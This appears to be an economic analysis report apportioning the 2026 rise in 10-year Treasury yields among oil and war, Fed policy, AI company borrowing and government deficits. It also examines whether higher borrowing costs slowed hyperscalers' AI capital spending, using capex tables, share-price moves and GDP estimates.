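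MSCI does not dismiss the effect, because borrowing on this scale could raise yields on all debt even when the bonds are poor substitutes. TwentyFour Asset Management concludes that hyperscalers add to the pressure on long-term yields but are not its source. *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that specialists were still debating the question in November, as insurers and pension funds bought more technology debt.

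### Dividing the rise from 4% to 5%

The 10-year yield rose by 1.1 percentage points between 27 February and 2 December. By December, higher inflation compensation explained almost none of the rise, so the war's lasting effect must have come through the Fed or the term premium.

Expected Fed policy probably explains at least half of the rise in the ten-year yield. Before the war, investors expected the overnight rate to be roughly 3% at the end of 2026. In early December they expected almost 4.7% by mid-2027, about 1.7 points higher. A gap of that size would add 0.5 points to the average expected overnight rate over ten years if investors thought it would last three years, and 0.85 points if they thought it would last five. That leaves 0.25 to 0.6 points for the term premium.

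But the Fed was mostly responding to other things. Investors had already raised the rate they expected by about 0.75 percentage points in March, when the war was by far the biggest news. The rest of the increase came later and had several causes, only some related to the war.

The table gives a rough division by cause, and counts the Fed's expected response under the cause the Fed was responding to. The ranges are judgements based on the evidence above, and their ends cannot all be right at once.

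| Cause | Part of the 1.1-point rise | How firmly it can be stated |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, the war and the inflation they caused | 0.3 to 0.7 points | Firm that it was large in March; uncertain afterwards |
| Stronger growth, other inflation and Warsh's approach at the Fed | 0.2 to 0.5 points | Firm that it mattered after March; the size is uncertain |
| AI companies' debt | 0.1 to 0.3 points | Fairly firm that it was above zero; the size is weakly supported |
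| Government borrowing | 0 to 0.2 points | Firm for the high level of yields; weak for the rise |

Oil and the war deserve the largest share of the blame, but they don't account for all of the half-point rise in March, part of which was a rebound from February's low. The March peak was only a little more than 0.2 points above the late-January yield of about 4.25%. The higher end of the range allows for July's renewed fighting and the Fed's response to it.

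The low figure for government borrowing may surprise investors who think the deficit is the main problem. Yields would very likely be lower if the government borrowed less. But the deficit was already large in February, so it can explain the rise only if investors became less willing to finance it. Some may have, since Axios reports that foreign central banks and finance ministries had become less willing to buy Treasuries. The federal deficit also doesn't fully explain a rise that affected most G7 countries.

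The AMRO results make it unlikely that AI debt had no effect, and PIMCO's estimate for May supports the low end of the range. The high end is Bank of America's 0.3 points if every corporate bond counts as AI debt, which is too high an estimate unless project vehicles and swaps added a lot. An effect between 0.1 and 0.2 points seems most likely. This excludes any effect AI investment had on yields by strengthening the economy, which belongs in the second row and may have been just as large.

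If the hyperscalers' own borrowing raised Treasury yields by 0.2 points, it would add at most about $450 million a year to the interest on the $223 billion of bonds they had sold by early September. The same increase would cost the government about $4 billion a year on a $2 trillion deficit.

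## Whether dearer debt slowed AI spending

By the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $85 billion more in 2026 than they had planned at the start of the year, although their borrowing costs had risen. Most of the changes they made to their plans were increases. In March, Melissa Otto of S&P Global had told Swift that companies might have to revise their spending in the first and second quarters if oil stayed expensive, and that cuts could bring a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets". Oil fell from its March peak but stayed well above its prewar price for most of the year.

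### Company plans after each quarter's results

The table shows the capex each company expected for 2026, in billions of dollars, as Fitzgerald tracked it. Microsoft's January figure is an estimate, and the totals are sums of the ranges.

| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
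| Microsoft | 140 | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 630–660 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Actual spending also rose, and its growth sped up each quarter while Treasury yields climbed. The four companies spent $133 billion in the first quarter, 72% more than a year earlier. They spent almost $172 billion in the second, up 77%, and more than $210 billion in the third, up 84%.

Microsoft was the exception, as its plan shrank by $20 billion between April and October. The timing of the reduction is unclear. Fitzgerald put the July total at over $735 billion, which fits only if Microsoft was still planning $190 billion. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* also reported in July that Microsoft's expectations for the year were unchanged. But Fitzgerald's October table gives $175 billion for July. Late deliveries of computing capacity from other firms explain the last $5 billion of the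 reduction. The reason for the other $15 billion is less clear, but it is unlikely to be dearer debt, because Microsoft was the only one of the four companies that could still pay for its capex and shareholder payments from its own cash flow. Cuts forced by interest rates should have appeared first at Amazon or Meta.

The dollar figures overstate how much more the companies were building. In April, Microsoft said its $190 billion plan included $25 billion for higher component prices, according to The Wealth Advisor. EMARKETER's *Big Tech’s AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reported that Amazon attributed the $20 billion it added in July to rising memory costs. Together these come to $45 billion, or about half of the $85 billion increase since January, though the share is approximate because Microsoft later lowered its plan. Higher prices can raise a company's budget even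 if it builds no more, so rising budgets don't rule out that interest rates may have slowed construction slightly.

The companies may also miss their spending forecasts. Meta had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in the third. Alphabet's spending would have to rise by at least 23%, compared with 14% in the third quarter. If they fall short, late deliveries will be a more likely cause than the cost of debt, because a company that wanted to save on interest could have lowered its forecast in October.

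### Plans for 2027

All the guidance for 2027 pointed to more spending. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said its capex would "increase significantly" and promised details with the fourth-quarter results, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). The guidance included no figures that a company would have to withdraw publicly if it changed its mind, but analysts had already made their own estimates.

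| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of analysts, reported by Jefferies | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | – | $1.04 trillion |
| Moody's | The same four, Oracle and CoreWeave | $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| TrendForce | The same four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

Jefferies put the consensus forecast for four big technology companies' capital spending in 2027 at $1.04 trillion, which implies a rise of about 42% from 2026 (金融界, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*, 2026). On 1 December, when the 10-year Treasury yield was above 5%, Moody's forecast that five large US cloud companies and CoreWeave would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 (金融界, *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元*, 2026). TrendForce, an electronics research firm, had raised its forecast of growth in hyperscalers' capital spending in 2027 from 50%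 to 60% (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

Estimates of AI spending depend as much on what counts as spending as on which companies are included. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a FactSet estimate that hyperscalers will spend almost $800 billion in 2026, including finance leases and customer prepayments. Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) reports a higher forecast from S&P Global Ratings, and none of the forecasters in this group expected spending to fall.

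### Why spending rose along with interest rates

A modest rise in interest rates stops only the projects that were barely worth building. Suppose a company's required return rises from 8% to 9%. A data centre that managers expect to earn 15% still goes ahead, and only projects with expected returns between 8% and 9% drop out. Amazon's managers had more profitable projects in mind. They called the investment "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and told analysts that the company's cloud business could grow more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028.

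Shortages weaken the effect further. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A company that can't get enough chips, power or finished buildings is already building less than it wants to. Higher rates reduce the amount it wants to build, but they don't reduce what it actually builds until that amount falls below what suppliers can deliver.

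Sales supported this confidence. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, was 48% higher. Some of that demand comes from AI developers that depend on investors, so it is less secure than the growth rates suggest. Even so, it was a stronger reason to keep building than an extra percentage point of interest on a bond was to stop.

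Interest was also small compared with the other costs. An extra half a percentage point on Amazon's first-quarter debt would add $267 million a year in interest. The $20 billion that Amazon added to its budget in July because of memory prices would cover that extra interest for 75 years.

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Contracts signed before the war help explain why spending didn't fall in 2026, but those signed afterwards are stronger evidence that dearer debt didn't slow it, because managers knew by then that rates had risen. Moody's count of commitments at the five hyperscalers rose from $969 billion in February to $2.8 trillion for the middle of the year. Leases that had not yet begun rose from $662 billion to $1 trillion. Even if Moody's widened its definition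 of commitments between the two counts, companies worried about the cost of capital would probably not have added so many leases.

The companies also kept building because they feared falling behind competitors. A general rise in Treasury yields raises borrowing costs for all of them, so none gains an advantage that would make the others give up.

### The argument that the effect comes later

2026 may have been too early to test whether dearer debt slowed AI spending. Data centres take years to plan and build, so spending that year largely reflects decisions from before the war. The 10-year Treasury yield reached 5.29% only at the end of September, and Meta paid about 7.5% on 30-year bonds only in November. Companies could first take those rates into account in their annual budgets for 2027, which they normally announce in late January or February.

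The companies also had much less cash of their own than when rates began to rise, so they depended more on lenders. In the 12 months to September, the four had combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft. Moody's expected the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026, while their cash flow after dividends in the 12 months to June was $644 billion. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Arete Research, a London firm, projected a $600 billion gap.

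Lenders were becoming less willing to lend. In November, Jefferies reported that spreads on the companies' bonds and the cost of insuring them had both risen markedly. It thought the credit market could turn the investment cycle. Its strategist Christopher Wood expected the spending race to peak in 2026 or at least pause. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, likewise argued that credit may determine the pace of AI. Matt Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, so he speaks for the people who buy these bonds and has an interest in companies believing they need to pay bond buyers more.

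The price of debt alone would probably still not be enough to slow spending. If the four companies borrowed $300 billion in 2027 at 2.5 percentage points more than before the war, they would pay an extra $7.5 billion a year in interest, or 0.7% of the capex that analysts expect. A limit on how much investors will lend could more plausibly have that effect. Once enough funds hold as much AI debt as they want, a slightly higher yield doesn't bring in another $100 billion. Oracle, which promised in October to restrict its new fundraising, had already come close to this limit. Moody's thought that most of the large companies could take on more debt, and that more of the risk would move to the banks and funds that finance data centres.

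Higher borrowing costs did not quickly slow AI spending at the biggest companies in 2026. That result is much weaker evidence about 2027, when they will need far more outside money.

### What the companies changed instead of spending less

The clearest change in 2026 was in the source of the money. On 1 June, Alphabet (2026) announced plans to raise $80 billion by selling shares. According to Semafor, a news site, this was its first straight share sale since 2005. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) gives the final size as $90 billion. Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) lists the parts of the fundraising.

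| Part of the sale | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold through banks | $18 billion |
| Preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones | $16.75 billion |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company | $10 billion |
| Shares to be sold gradually on the stock market | Up to $40 billion |
| Extra shares the banks could choose to buy | About $5.2 billion |

The headline amount overstates how much new money was meant for data centres. Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion from the gradual sales for tax on its employees' shares. When staff receive shares as pay, Alphabet keeps some of them back and pays the tax in cash. It now planned to replace that cash by selling new shares worth about as much as those it kept back. Alphabet said it could use the money from the first three parts of the sale, about $45 billion, for AI infrastructure.

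Selling shares to cover the $30 billion of tax still leaves Alphabet with $30 billion more for data centres, because it would otherwise have paid the tax from cash it could spend on anything. The $12.4 billion of shares it sold in the third quarter probably came from this programme, since the other sales closed in early June.

The terms of Alphabet's share sale suggest that the high cost of debt was not the reason for it. The preferred shares pay a dividend of 6.25% a year until they convert in 2029, or about $1.05 billion a year on $16.75 billion. Alphabet's 10-year bonds in August had a coupon of 5.45%, or about 4.3% after tax relief, so for three years the preferred shares cost Alphabet more in annual payments than a bond would have. In return, it never has to repay the $16.75 billion in cash. Alphabet said it sold the shares to fund its investments "in a balanced way" and keep its balance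 sheet healthy, which fits a company more worried about how much debt it had than about the interest rate.

Alphabet also stopped its buybacks, so within a year it went from returning cash to shareholders to raising it from them. Meta prepared to sell shares too, which its bond investors noticed in November.

Meta relied more heavily on leases. Its future data centre leases grew from $183 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. It also owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Meta's share is $8.2 billion, so other investors and lenders have to provide the remaining $32.8 billion. Like Alphabet's share sale, this approach protects the balance sheet at some extra cost.

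Delays were the only adjustment that reduced spending in 2026, and they had little to do with interest rates. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in July–September, less than analysts had predicted, because capacity arrived late. It expected to spend more than $50 billion the next quarter. Moody's thought shortages of chips and power would also make construction slower and more expensive in 2027.

### How share prices reacted

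Large technology companies lost more than $850 billion of market value in one week of March, partly because of higher Treasury yields. But investors also faced expensive oil and a war that might weaken the whole economy, and they already doubted the returns on AI, so the whole loss can't be attributed to higher interest rates.

In April investors seemed willing to accept larger budgets. Alphabet raised its capital spending plan and said it would spend significantly more in 2027, and its shares still rose 7%, helped by strong growth at Google Cloud.

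By July investors had turned against AI spending (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*). Alphabet raised its spending plan again, and this time its shares fell, even though its revenue was 2.2% higher than analysts had expected (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). Meta's shares fell 7.5% after its quarterly free cash flow dropped 91%. The main difference from April was that Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative, so investors could no longer assume that it would pay for its expansion itself.

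Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, which cut its market value by $500 billion. Chittum calls it the worst trading day in the company's history. Treasury yields are a poor explanation, because the 10-year yield had fallen by about a third of a percentage point since the end of September. Alphabet had given investors other reasons to sell. Search revenue growth slowed to 12%, from 17% the quarter before, which raised fears that AI was taking users from Google's main business. Earnings per share were $2.12, compared with the roughly $3.01 analysts expected, and losses on investments accounted for only 55 cents of the difference.

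Amazon's shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading the same day, after its results also disappointed. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reported that Meta was down about 10% since its results, while Microsoft ended Thursday 0.2% lower. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, but it had also beaten analysts' forecasts, so cash may not explain its smaller fall.

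Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Alphabet's shares were trading at about $290 on the evening of 28 October, compared with roughly $355 in its June sale, so it would have to sell about 34 million shares instead of 28 million to raise $10 billion. If demand falls for both shares and bonds, the companies will have fewer ways to keep spending more than they earn. That seems a more serious threat to their plans than the rise in Treasury yields was.

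### What a cut would do to the US economy

Jefferies estimated that AI investment made up nearly 48% of the rise in American real GDP over four quarters. Any estimate of this kind depends on how it treats imports. GDP measures production inside the country:

**GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports**

If Microsoft buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP doesn't change. An estimate that counts the server as investment without subtracting the import overstates AI's contribution to growth. If half of AI investment were spent on imported equipment, subtracting imports would reduce AI's estimated share of growth from 48% to 24%.

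Imports are likely to be a large part of the total. In the third quarter, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure, and data centres the other 35%. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, but construction is mostly local. Higher component prices are another reason for caution, because paying more for the same memory chips does not raise real GDP, which excludes price increases.

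Growth also depends on the change in spending from one year to the next, so the four companies would stop contributing to it if they spent the same amount again. The table shows three possibilities for 2027, starting from spending of $730 billion in 2026 and GDP of about $32 trillion. The last column assumes, as an extreme case, that equipment makes up 65% of the spending and is all imported.

| Spending in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Direct effect on GDP, no imports | Direct effect on GDP, 65% imported |
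|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1.04 trillion | +$310 billion | +1.0% | +0.3% |
| Stays at $730 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls by 10% | −$73 billion | −0.2% | −0.1% |

If spending stayed level instead of rising as analysts expect, growth would be 0.3 to 1 percentage point lower. A 10% cut would lower it by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The effect is probably nearer the bottom of both ranges, but not at it, because American companies make some of the equipment and design most of the chips.

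The table leaves out what would happen next. Builders and equipment makers would lose work, and a fall in technology shares would make households that own them less willing to spend. But the companies would also borrow less, and the Fed would have more reason to cut rates, which would help home buyers and other businesses. Lower rates usually take a year or more to have their full effect, while a cancelled transformer order affects the factory almost at once.
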